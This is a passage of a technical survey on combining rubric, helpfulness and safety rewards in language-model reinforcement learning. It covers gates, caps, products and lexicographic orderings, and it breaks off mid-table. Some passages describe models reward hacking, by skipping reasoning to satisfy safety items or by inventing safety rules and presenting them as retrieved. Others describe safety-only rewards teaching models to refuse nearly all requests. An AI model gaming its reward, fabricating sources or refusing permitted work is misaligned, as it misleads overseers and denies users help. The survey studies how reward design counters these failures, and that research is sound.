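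To measure this, they took 1,000 training answers that a judge had credited for a particular item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic sentences, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to the verdict, especially for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge.

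Making such an item essential would not help, because a judge that wrongly gives credit for the item also opens the gate. Fan and Yoon instead have the judge give three scores for each item, each between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is present, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The item's score is the lowest of the three:

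$$\rho_k = \min\bigl(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\bigr)$$

The stent answer should now get nothing for the location item, since its coverage is zero. An answer that states the wrong sample size for a study has coverage but fails on satisfaction. The judge gives all three scores in one reply, so they may share a mistake. But the judge now has to state separately whether the content is present, which makes missing content harder to overlook.

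The cap comes next. Let $S$ be the weighted sum of the item scores, with faults subtracted and the result limited to between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the judge's score for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and let $Q$ be the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. The rubric reward is

$$R^{\text{rub}} = \min(S, U) \cdot \frac{1 + Q}{2}$$

The cap $U$ covers claims that no rubric item mentions. Without it, an answer could meet every item and invent facts elsewhere without penalty. Unlike a fixed cap for answers that fail a critical item, $U$ depends on how well the answer's claims are supported. If $U$ is 0.5, an answer with $S = 0.8$ drops to 0.5, and meeting more items doesn't raise its reward until its claims are better supported. An answer with $S = 0.4$ stays at 0.4, so its unsupported claims don't lower its reward. Multiplying $S$ by $U$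 would reduce the two scores to 0.4 and 0.2. The last factor is a soft gate that can at most halve the reward.

An answer that says very little can have full support, because it makes no doubtful claims. The coverage scores have to be low for such an answer. The cap also doesn't limit the whole reward. Training adds 0.3 times a second score, which measures how many multiple-choice questions a small model can answer after reading the response. An answer with no support could still earn up to 0.3 from this second score.

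*MetaRubric* has no veto items. Its rubric weights start at 4 for a nice-to-have item, 5 for a should-have, 6 for a must-have and 8 for a contraindication, and later adjustments stay within 20%, so two nice-to-have items can offset a contraindication. The design guards against unearned credit but does little to stop credit earned on some items from making up for failures on others.

The method also rewrites unclear items, adjusts weights during training, and pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact has changed. The ablations use 4-billion-parameter models on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, and on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. The last two rows are derived from the drops the paper reports.

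| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Without coverage, support and the cap | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| With the checks and cap, but a fixed rubric | 9.85 | 21.95 |

Removing the item checks and the cap together lowers scores by 1.22 and 2.59 points, so the cap's own effect is unknown. This is the only one of the three online training methods here with a test of its gate.

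The last row makes the result harder to interpret. That version keeps the checks and the cap and only stops the rubric from changing, yet it scores below ordinary GRPO on both tests. If the checks were useful by themselves, it should have scored higher, unless the quality factor, the multiple-choice reward or the paired prompts lowered the score. Perhaps strict checks work only when the items clearly define what counts as evidence, which is the purpose of the rewriting. Each version had only one training run, so chance could also explain differences of about a point.

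In some cases, changing the optimizer helped about as much as the whole MetaRubric method. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard with the same 4B model, slightly more than MetaRubric's 13.02. On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical abstracts, the 4B model's accuracy was 72.4% with ordinary GRPO, 76.6% with Dr. GRPO, and 78.4% with MetaRubric.

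## Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A reward for safety alone can teach a model to refuse every request, because a model that always refuses never gives a dangerous answer. Developers therefore also score helpfulness, and must decide how to combine the two scores. OpenAI multiplies them, which makes safety a soft gate on helpfulness. Earlier designs switched between the two scores or added them.

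### A switch and a sum

Meta trained the chat version of *Llama 2* (2023) with two reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score answers. One scores safety and the other helpfulness. With $R_s$ and $R_h$ as the two scores, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

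Meta tags prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. Helpfulness has no effect on the reward for those prompts, so a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 gets a higher reward than a useful answer with 0.90. On all other prompts, the safety score matters only when it is below the threshold. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

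The switch works like a cap, because an answer below the threshold can never receive more than 0.15. Such an answer can still score higher than a safe answer that is nearly useless, for example one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so about one in nine of the answers it flagged was safe, and it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. The tags partly make up for the missed answers, since they apply the safety score to risky prompts even when the answer is above the threshold.

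OpenAI used a sum in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and add points for following safety rules:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user." The rules depend on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal, while a request to classify a hateful text calls for compliance.

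To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them according to OpenAI's policy. They then fitted the weights so that the better answer in each pair would score at least one point more than the worse one. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\bigr)$$

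Like a gate, the fitted weights are meant to make forbidden content lose however high its helpfulness score is. But the fit covers only answers like the generated ones, so an unusually helpful violation could still score high enough to win.

In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the resulting model produced forbidden content in 2.7% of its answers and refused 3.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings produced no forbidden content but refused 15.3% of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. When they made those weights ten times larger, the model became about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, but it refused more harmless requests than the model with fitted weights. The size of the safety term therefore needs tuning. Multiplying two scores that both run from 0 to 1 avoids this tuning.

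### Severity and indirect help

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the product of helpfulness and safety scores that OpenAI used as a reward in training GPT-5. The paper starts from a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when a reworded request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

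The newer method scores the answer instead. Its safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between if it is a borderline, less serious violation. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer helps directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting safe alternatives that serve the user's goals.

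The table applies the reward $h \cdot s$ to invented scores for five possible answers to a risky request. The last column gives the plain average of the two scores for comparison.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Full answer with a mild violation | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Safe but thin answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
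| Refusal that offers nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A useless refusal and a severe violation both score zero. If a model produced only these two kinds of answer, the reward would not favor the refusal. The design therefore depends on giving credit for indirect help, so that a good refusal scores higher than a violation.

The gate still lets extra helpfulness compensate for some loss of safety, which is why the mild violation beats the thin answer. In general, a fully helpful answer with safety score $s$ beats every fully safe answer whose helpfulness is below $s$. A strict priority for safety would reverse that order. Whether the compensation is acceptable depends on how harmful an answer can be and still get a score like 0.4.

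### How much the product differs from an average

The average ranks the five answers in exactly the same order. The reason is a small identity:

$$hs = (h + s - 1) + (1 - h)(1 - s)$$

The last term is zero whenever an answer has full marks for helpfulness or safety, and all five answers do. The product is then twice the average minus 1, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either reward.

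If two severe violations both have a safety score of 0, but helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging gives them rewards of 0.45 and 0.15, which favors the more useful set of dangerous instructions. Multiplying gives both 0. The main argument for multiplying is that the incentive to be helpful shrinks as answers become more dangerous, since an increase in helpfulness raises the product by only $s$ times that amount, where $s$ is the safety score. The drawback is that unhelpful answers have little incentive to become safe. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.1 can gain at most 0.1 by doing so.

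OpenAI did not compare the product with a sum. The closest test is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which combines a quality score with a diversity score. Multiplying worked better than adding on AlpacaEval 2.0 and about equally well on two other benchmarks. The paper uses the product partly because adding requires putting the scores on matching scales and tuning a weight. These results only weakly support multiplying by a safety score, since a lack of diversity is hardly comparable to a dangerous answer.

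*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) provides more direct evidence for grading safety instead of using a yes-or-no verdict. It uses a judge's probability that an answer is safe as the reward, which works better than reducing the same judge's output to yes or no. This reward makes the model less helpful, but adding a helpfulness term restores most of the lost helpfulness. However, the probability measures the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the violation is minor, whereas OpenAI's score is meant to measure how serious the violation is.

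### Safe-completions against refusal training

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. It also compared the production models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, data and general ability as well as in safety training.

Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each pair of answers. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The helpfulness figures below are the shares of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

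| Comparison | Training | Share of answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Production | Refusals (o3) | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production | Safe-completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Helpfulness rose substantially, and safety did not decline. The share of answers with the lowest safety rating fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half in production.

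OpenAI also had a language model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, the model trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on others. But it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although the researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious. A soft gate does allow mild violations, but the experiment can't show whether the gate caused these failures.

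Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. The training rewards the same indirect help that earns a higher score on this scale, which probably explains part of the gain. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers decided for themselves which answer was more helpful.

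On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many ways besides safe-completion training, and those differences could explain much of the drop. In the controlled experiment, the model trained on safe-completions was as safe as the other model on the biology prompts and more helpful. Its unsafe answers on the general prompts were also less severe, so the drop from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking probably isn't due only to GPT-5 being a stronger model.

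Even the controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised training before reinforcement learning also changed. The refusal model learned from examples that either comply or refuse, while the other model's examples also include answers that give general information but leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behavior to focus on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which may account for some of the difference.

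Mu and colleagues did test the two stages separately for their additive reward. Training on the new examples without the new reward made the model moderately safer. Training with the new reward but without the new examples did well on safety but led to more refusals of harmless requests. If safe-completions work similarly, both stages contributed to the result. The safe-completions experiment provides good evidence for the whole method but little evidence on whether multiplying the scores is better than combining them another way.

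OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no reward formula, so it's unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, which means that who is asking matters again, as well as what the answer contains.

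### Ranking refusals above violations

The tie between a useless refusal and a severe violation is avoidable. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a reward with two caps. If $H$ is the score from a helpfulness reward model, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

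Safe answers other than refusals rank first as long as they score above −5 for helpfulness, and refusals with scores between −10 and −5 rank above violations. The first cap also applies to unsafe reasoning, whereas OpenAI multiplies scores for the final answer only.

The report compares this reward with one that gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other. The results below are for Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode, on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Two judges scored safety.

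| Reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5 |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5 |
| Two caps | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7 |

The model trained with the safety-only reward learned to refuse almost everything. The model trained with the capped reward did not, but it scored lower on safety, by about 2 points when WildGuard was the judge and by 13 points when Qwen3-235B was. With reasoning turned on, its score on the science test GPQA also fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

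A weakness of this reward is that it caps every refusal at −5, even one that offers good alternatives. All the training prompts were harmful, and for some of them a refusal is presumably the best possible answer. Such a refusal would still score higher than a violation, but it would score the same as a curt refusal unless the helpfulness score is already below −5. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety gives those two refusals different scores, but it doesn't separate a curt refusal from a severe violation.

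*SafeSearch* (2025) trains web-search agents with a reward that is negative for unsafe final answers and increases with helpfulness for safe ones. It also rewards safe search queries and penalizes unsafe ones. Otherwise, an agent could run a dangerous search without penalty as long as its final answer was safe.

### Agents that don't finish or don't reason

An agent can do harm through its actions before it writes an answer. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole run on four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what information it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and how helpful it is. The rubric score is a weighted average from −1 to 1. Some items are strict, but failing one penalizes only its own dimension, so high scores on the other three can still compensate.

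Helpfulness has a weight of 0 on harmful tasks and 3 on benign ones, where the other dimensions have a weight of 0.5 each. *Llama 2* similarly ignores helpfulness on prompts with a safety tag.

Two further rules apply outside the rubric:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rubric}} - 0.6\,e & \text{if the run finishes} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the reasoning before the final response is empty and 0 otherwise. The first rule is needed because a run that hits the token limit is too incomplete to score reliably. For example, an agent that has not yet called a forbidden tool might have been about to call it. The second rule prevents a form of reward hacking in which the model skips its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety items. This is a real risk because 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks are harmful, so an automatic refusal would often score well.

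Neither rule is a veto. A run with a perfect rubric score but no reasoning receives 0.4, the same as a run with reasoning that satisfies 70% of the weighted items in every dimension. An unfinished run receives a fixed −0.5, but a finished run that satisfies fewer than a quarter of the items scores even lower, so an agent doing that badly would score higher by never finishing.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a hard gate against a similar shortcut. Its model is supposed to look up safety rules before answering, but it sometimes invented the rules and presented them as retrieved. Such an answer now receives 0, but the scores for safety and compliance are added together. On sensitive prompts, a safe answer earns 0.5 and a compliant one earns 1.0, so an unsafe answer that complies would beat a safe but needless refusal.

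Loye and colleagues compare their reward with one that multiplies yes-or-no checks. On a harmful task, the multiplied reward is 1 only if the agent finishes, refuses and calls no tools. On a sensitive task, it is 1 only if the agent finishes, uses at least one tool and uses only safe tools. The table gives average failure rates on four safety benchmarks and scores on a test of ordinary tool use.

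| Model and reward | Average risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiplied checks | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, multiplied checks | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |

RUBAS is clearly safer on the smaller model and only slightly safer on the larger one. In one test, a user asked a phone agent to delete unnecessary files and apps. The model trained with multiplied checks deleted a camera app and a banking app without asking, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation first. The simpler, multiplied reward has no item for asking first, so this difference probably comes from RUBAS's richer rubric and not from adding scores instead of multiplying them.

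On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the multiplied checks failed completely, and the model stopped making usable tool calls. Training with a single safety verdict of 1 or −1 also failed completely, even though that reward gave unfinished runs −0.5. This fixed penalty is therefore not enough to keep training stable. The researchers removed each rubric dimension in turn and found that response safety mattered most, since removing it lowered the safety score by 12 points. They did not train a model without either of the two fixed penalties.

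## Ranking items by priority instead of zeroing the reward

A veto gives every failing answer the same reward, whereas a lexicographic ordering still ranks failing answers. Among answers that pass a veto, the remaining items earn ordinary points and can compensate for one another, but in a lexicographic ordering a lower item only breaks ties on the items above it. Suppose two answers to the chest-pain question both give the emergency advice. One also explains the causes (weight 3), while the other asks about medication and uses plain language (weights 2 and 1). A veto reward scores both at 0.7, but a lexicographic ordering ranks the first higher because explaining the causes has the highest priority of the three remaining items.

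### Why the first criterion needs a threshold

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) brought priority orderings into reinforcement learning. Its example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to one plate, someone may steal the other. The donkey's first priority is to eat, and its second is to guard the plates.

Gábor and colleagues stop counting food once the donkey has enough to survive. All strategies that keep it alive then tie on food, and the one that loses the fewest plates ranks first. Without this threshold, the number of plates lost would hardly ever matter, because two strategies rarely yield exactly the same amount of food. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general rule of setting a threshold for every objective except the last.

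### Weights that reproduce the order

Yes-or-no items produce ties without a threshold, and a weighted sum can always reproduce their order. Rubrics often sort items into tiers of equal priority. If tier $t$ has $n_t$ items, each with weight $W_t$, the condition is

$$W_t > \sum_{u > t} n_u W_u$$

where the sum covers all lower tiers. Take the highest tier in which two answers satisfy different numbers of items. The better answer gains at least $W_t$ there, and the other can't recover that much even by satisfying every lower item. The doubling weights used earlier are the case of one item per tier.

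Giving more important items larger weights does not guarantee that they take priority. In *MetaRubric*, two nice-to-have items can offset a contraindication. The weight adjustments that Fan and Yoon allow during training can also reverse the order of two neighboring classes, if a should-have item's weight rises from 5 to 6 while a must-have item's falls from 6 to 5.

Weights can also enforce the priority order for graded scores if there is a smallest step between them. For two whole-number scores from 1 to 10, any weight above 9 on the first is enough when the second has a weight of 1. Continuous scores have no smallest step, so no weight guarantees the order, and the uneven reward gains that Fan and colleagues describe can easily reverse it.

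### EvoIdeator's inverted reward

*EvoIdeator* trains Qwen3-4B to write research proposals, which a judge checks against nine yes-or-no items. The five primary items cover grounding in earlier work, feasibility, the research problem, risks and method. The four secondary items cover layout, writing, innovation and length. The model writes a draft, reads the judge's comments on the failed items and revises the draft. Its total reward is the draft's reward plus the revision's.

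If a proposal satisfies $P$ primary and $S$ secondary items, the printed reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

According to the paper, secondary items are a useful signal early in training but should not dilute that signal once the primary items are nearly complete. However, removing $S$ from the sum also takes away points a proposal already had. A proposal that satisfies all nine items gets 5, while one that satisfies three primary and four secondary items gets 7, the highest reward possible.

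The table compares this rule with two that do put primary items first.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | As printed | $5P + S$ | $5\min(P, 4) + S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The printed rule isn't lexicographic on either side of the threshold, because secondary items never break a tie when there are four or more primary items and fully compensate for missing primary items when there are fewer.

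The simplest correction is $5P + S$, which makes one primary item worth more than all four secondary items together. The last column adds a threshold like the donkey's, so four primary items are enough and the fifth earns no reward. A designer could instead count the fifth among the tie-breakers and raise the weight from 5 to 6.

Swapping the two cases of the printed formula would also make every proposal with at least four primary items score higher than every proposal with fewer. A simple misprint is unlikely, though, because the paper's explanation matches the printed formula. The appendix contains prompts and plots but no code or alternative formula, so the training could still have used a different rule.

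If training used the printed rule, the inversion probably affected revisions much more than drafts. On the test set, the trained model's drafts satisfied an average of 1.45 primary items, and its revisions satisfied 3.17. If the items were independent, fewer than 1% of drafts but about a third of revisions would satisfy four or more. Nearly all revisions satisfy the layout and writing items, and for those revisions, satisfying a fourth primary item lowers the reward from at least 5 to 4. These are rough estimates, partly because the test used a different judge from training.

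None of the paper's results isolates the effect of this reward. The ablation removes the judge's written comments and leaves the reward unchanged. Training raised the number of primary items satisfied in revisions from 2.68 to 3.17, but rewarding a simple count of all nine items might have done the same. The paper presents weak scores on innovation and length as the expected trade-off for putting rigor first. But of the two, training lowered only the length score, from 0.33 to 0.18, and raised innovation from 0.41 to 0.47.

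### Priority between answers and priority on average

Even $5P + S$ enforces priority only when comparing individual answers. Training maximizes the average reward, so secondary items satisfied in some answers can offset primary items missed in others. Suppose one model always satisfies four primary items and no secondary ones, for an average reward of 20. Another satisfies four of each in 90% of its answers, and three primary and four secondary items in the other 10%. Its average is 23.5, so training favors it, although it satisfies fewer primary items on average.

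Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the ordering to averages instead. Their method looks for the policies with the highest expected first reward and chooses among those by the second, so it would pick the first model. They note that, in general, this goal can't be expressed as a single reward in a straightforward way. Their method also treats policies as tied if their first rewards are within a small tolerance of each other.

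For a rubric, the stricter version isn't obviously better. A designer might accept an occasional missing primary item in return for much better writing, but probably wouldn't accept an occasional missing emergency referral.

### Preference pairs in SPA

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains a model on pairs of answers in which harmlessness, or honesty in some experiments, takes priority over helpfulness. The method applies this ordering without choosing weights for the two goals.

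The textbook approach would first make the model as harmless as possible and then improve its helpfulness without giving up any harmlessness. The researchers call this infeasible because its guarantees depend on conditions that language models don't meet, such as convexity, which rules out local optima where training could get stuck. Ordinary language model training lacks convexity too, so this is a better reason to doubt the guarantee than to reject the procedure. Skalse and colleagues also describe a way to optimize all the goals at once, at different speeds, with penalties when performance on a higher-priority goal falls. Neither paper tries this on a language model.

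SPA works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness.
2. It reads all the answers and scores, and writes an improved answer.
3. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. It also drops prompts where the scores vary too much or too little.
4. In each training pair, the preferred answer is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if they tie. The differences on the two scores must add up to a minimum amount.
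5. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Self-Criticism is an earlier method in which a model evaluates its own answers. The weighted sums use the same kind of self-assigned scores as SPA but choose the preferred answer by weighting harmlessness and helpfulness in a fixed ratio.

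| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Weighted sum, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted sum, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matches the best harmlessness score and is more helpful than any of the weighted sums, but the priority ordering can explain little of this. When scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, weighting harmlessness over helpfulness 9:1 ranks answers exactly as SPA does, except that it ties two answers when one is a point more harmless and the other is nine points more helpful. The two methods should therefore agree on almost every pair, yet their helpfulness scores differ by almost a full point. SPA's improved answers and its filter are more likely explanations. Chance may also contribute, since harmlessness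 doesn't rise steadily with its weight.

SPA was also tested on two sets of prompts not used in training. On JailbreakTrigger, it improved both harmlessness and helpfulness. On WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, a trade that strictly prioritizing harmlessness permits.

### Small gains at the top

A strict ordering that puts harmlessness first ranks an answer scoring 10 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness above one scoring 9 for harmlessness and 10 for helpfulness, even though the one-point difference in harmlessness may be noise in the model's scoring of itself. OpenAI's soft product would score the second answer much higher.

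SPA's training loss makes this problem worse. It gives more weight to pairs whose total scores are further apart, and each total counts harmlessness and helpfulness equally. The totals here are 11 and 19, so the pair has a large weight. If the preferred answer instead scored 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scored 6 and 7, both totals would be 13 and the weight would be zero. The model would then learn nothing from the pair, even though the preferred answer is three points higher on harmlessness.

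A threshold would help here as well. If every harmlessness score of 8 or more counted as a tie, helpfulness would decide between the answers that scored 9 and 10. The designer would then have to decide how much harmlessness is enough, a choice that strict priority seems to avoid.

### What normalization does to the lower tiers

Large weights on the top tier also leave little signal for the lower tiers. Suppose two proposals satisfy five primary items each and two others satisfy one each, and in each pair the first proposal satisfies four secondary items and the second satisfies none. The reward $5P + S$ gives the first pair 29 and 25 and the second pair 9 and 5. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, so the four secondary items raise the advantage by only 0.39 within each pair. If all nine items had equal weight, they would raise it by 1.41.

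More tiers make the problem worse. If each of nine items weighs twice as much as the next and half the group fails the first, satisfying the last changes the advantage by less than 0.01. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to a shared denominator, which lets the reward with the largest scale dominate.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results. With the two tiers weighted equally, the four proposals score 2, 0, 0 and −2 before a final rescaling. Secondary items count fully again, but they can also make up for missing primary items again, so the proposal with five primary items and no secondary ones ties with the one that has one primary item and four secondary ones.

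*GOPO* (2026) avoids this by using only the ranks. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The four proposals would get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whatever the size of the tier weights. This keeps the order and gives the secondary items a clear effect. But losing four primary items now lowers a perfect proposal's advantage only twice as much as losing four secondary ones, compared with five times as much under $5P + S$.

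#### When the tie-breaker takes over

The opposite problem arises when all answers in a group tie on the top item. The tie-breaker alone then determines the differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to full size, however small the tie-breaker's weight.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues probably shows this effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one yes-or-no reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With any length weight below 1, the sum of the two rewards ranks answers by correctness first and length second. But reducing that weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. The researchers attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. A more specific explanation is that when no rollout solves a problem, the rewards differ only by length,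 and GRPO's normalization cancels out the length weight.

They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, which makes it a gated item. With separate normalization, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, to 57.7%, from 53.1% with equal weights and no gate. The share of overlong answers on AIME also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose on AIME but fell on three of the other four tests. The paper also reports that the gate protected accuracy better than lowering the weight on length did. Ranking failing answers can therefore do harm when the tie-breaker is as easy to satisfy as being short.

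Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, combine an ordering with such a gate. They rank correct answers above wrong ones, then rank only the correct ones by length, in steps of 2,048 tokens, and use a reward model to break the remaining ties. One version of their reward depends only on rank. Another gives 1 for a correct answer and adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for rank, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one.

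They also limit the advantages, so a correct answer's advantage can't go below −0.001 and a wrong answer's can't go above 0.001. In the chest-pain group with a critical weight of 7, the same limit would reduce B's advantage from +0.73 to almost zero, while C and D would keep their different negative values. Failing answers would then get almost no reinforcement, as under a veto, but their advantages would not all be equal.

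Niu and colleagues tested the tiers separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing correctness from the ranking lowered the average score on six mathematics tests from 47.1 to 45.7, while removing length left it almost unchanged at 47.2. This is only modest evidence for putting correctness first, because each version has one reported result and the task is one where a program can check correctness.

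## What gates do to the gradient and to exploration

The cost of treating all failing answers alike depends mainly on the gate pass rate, the share of sampled answers that pass.

### Gate times quality

Suppose the reward is $vQ$, where $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the gate and 0 if it doesn't, and $Q$ is its quality from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the gate pass rate and $q$ the average quality of the answers that pass. The expected reward is $J = pq$, and the product rule gives its gradient:

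$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla q + q\,\nabla p$$

With a gate, the expected reward is the pass rate times the average quality of passing answers, so the gradient on each is scaled by the other. With a pass rate of 5% and a quality of 0.6, raising quality by 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the expected reward, while raising the pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.006, twelve times as much. At a pass rate of 95%, the same increase in quality adds 0.0095, while the increase in pass rate still adds 0.006. A gate therefore makes training concentrate on passing first and on quality later, without an explicit schedule.

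The gradient towards passing the gate is weak when the pass rate $p$ is low, because the model rarely samples a passing answer to reinforce. If $p$ is a logistic function of a single parameter, its derivative with respect to that parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but less than 0.05 at 5%.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive a matching result for GRPO. They study a product of two scores and split up the numerator of its advantage. For a gate and a quality score, the result is

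$$vQ - \operatorname{mean}(vQ) = v\,(Q - \mu_Q) + \mu_Q\,(v - \mu_v) - \operatorname{cov}(v, Q)$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\mu_Q$ are the group means. For a failing answer, $v = 0$ and the first term disappears. What remains is the same for every failing answer in the group, so an answer that narrowly misses the gate gets the same advantage as one that ignores the question.

### When every item must hold

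In a conjunctive group, every item acts as a gate on the others. If the items are independent and the model satisfies item $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected credit and its derivative are

$$J = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_k} = \prod_{j \ne k} p_j$$

When every item is a gate, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to one item's pass probability is the product of the other items' pass probabilities. In a sum of $K$ equally weighted items, it is always $1/K$. The table compares the two for ten items.

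| Chance of satisfying each item | All ten hold | Gradient on one item, conjunctive group | Gradient on one item, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
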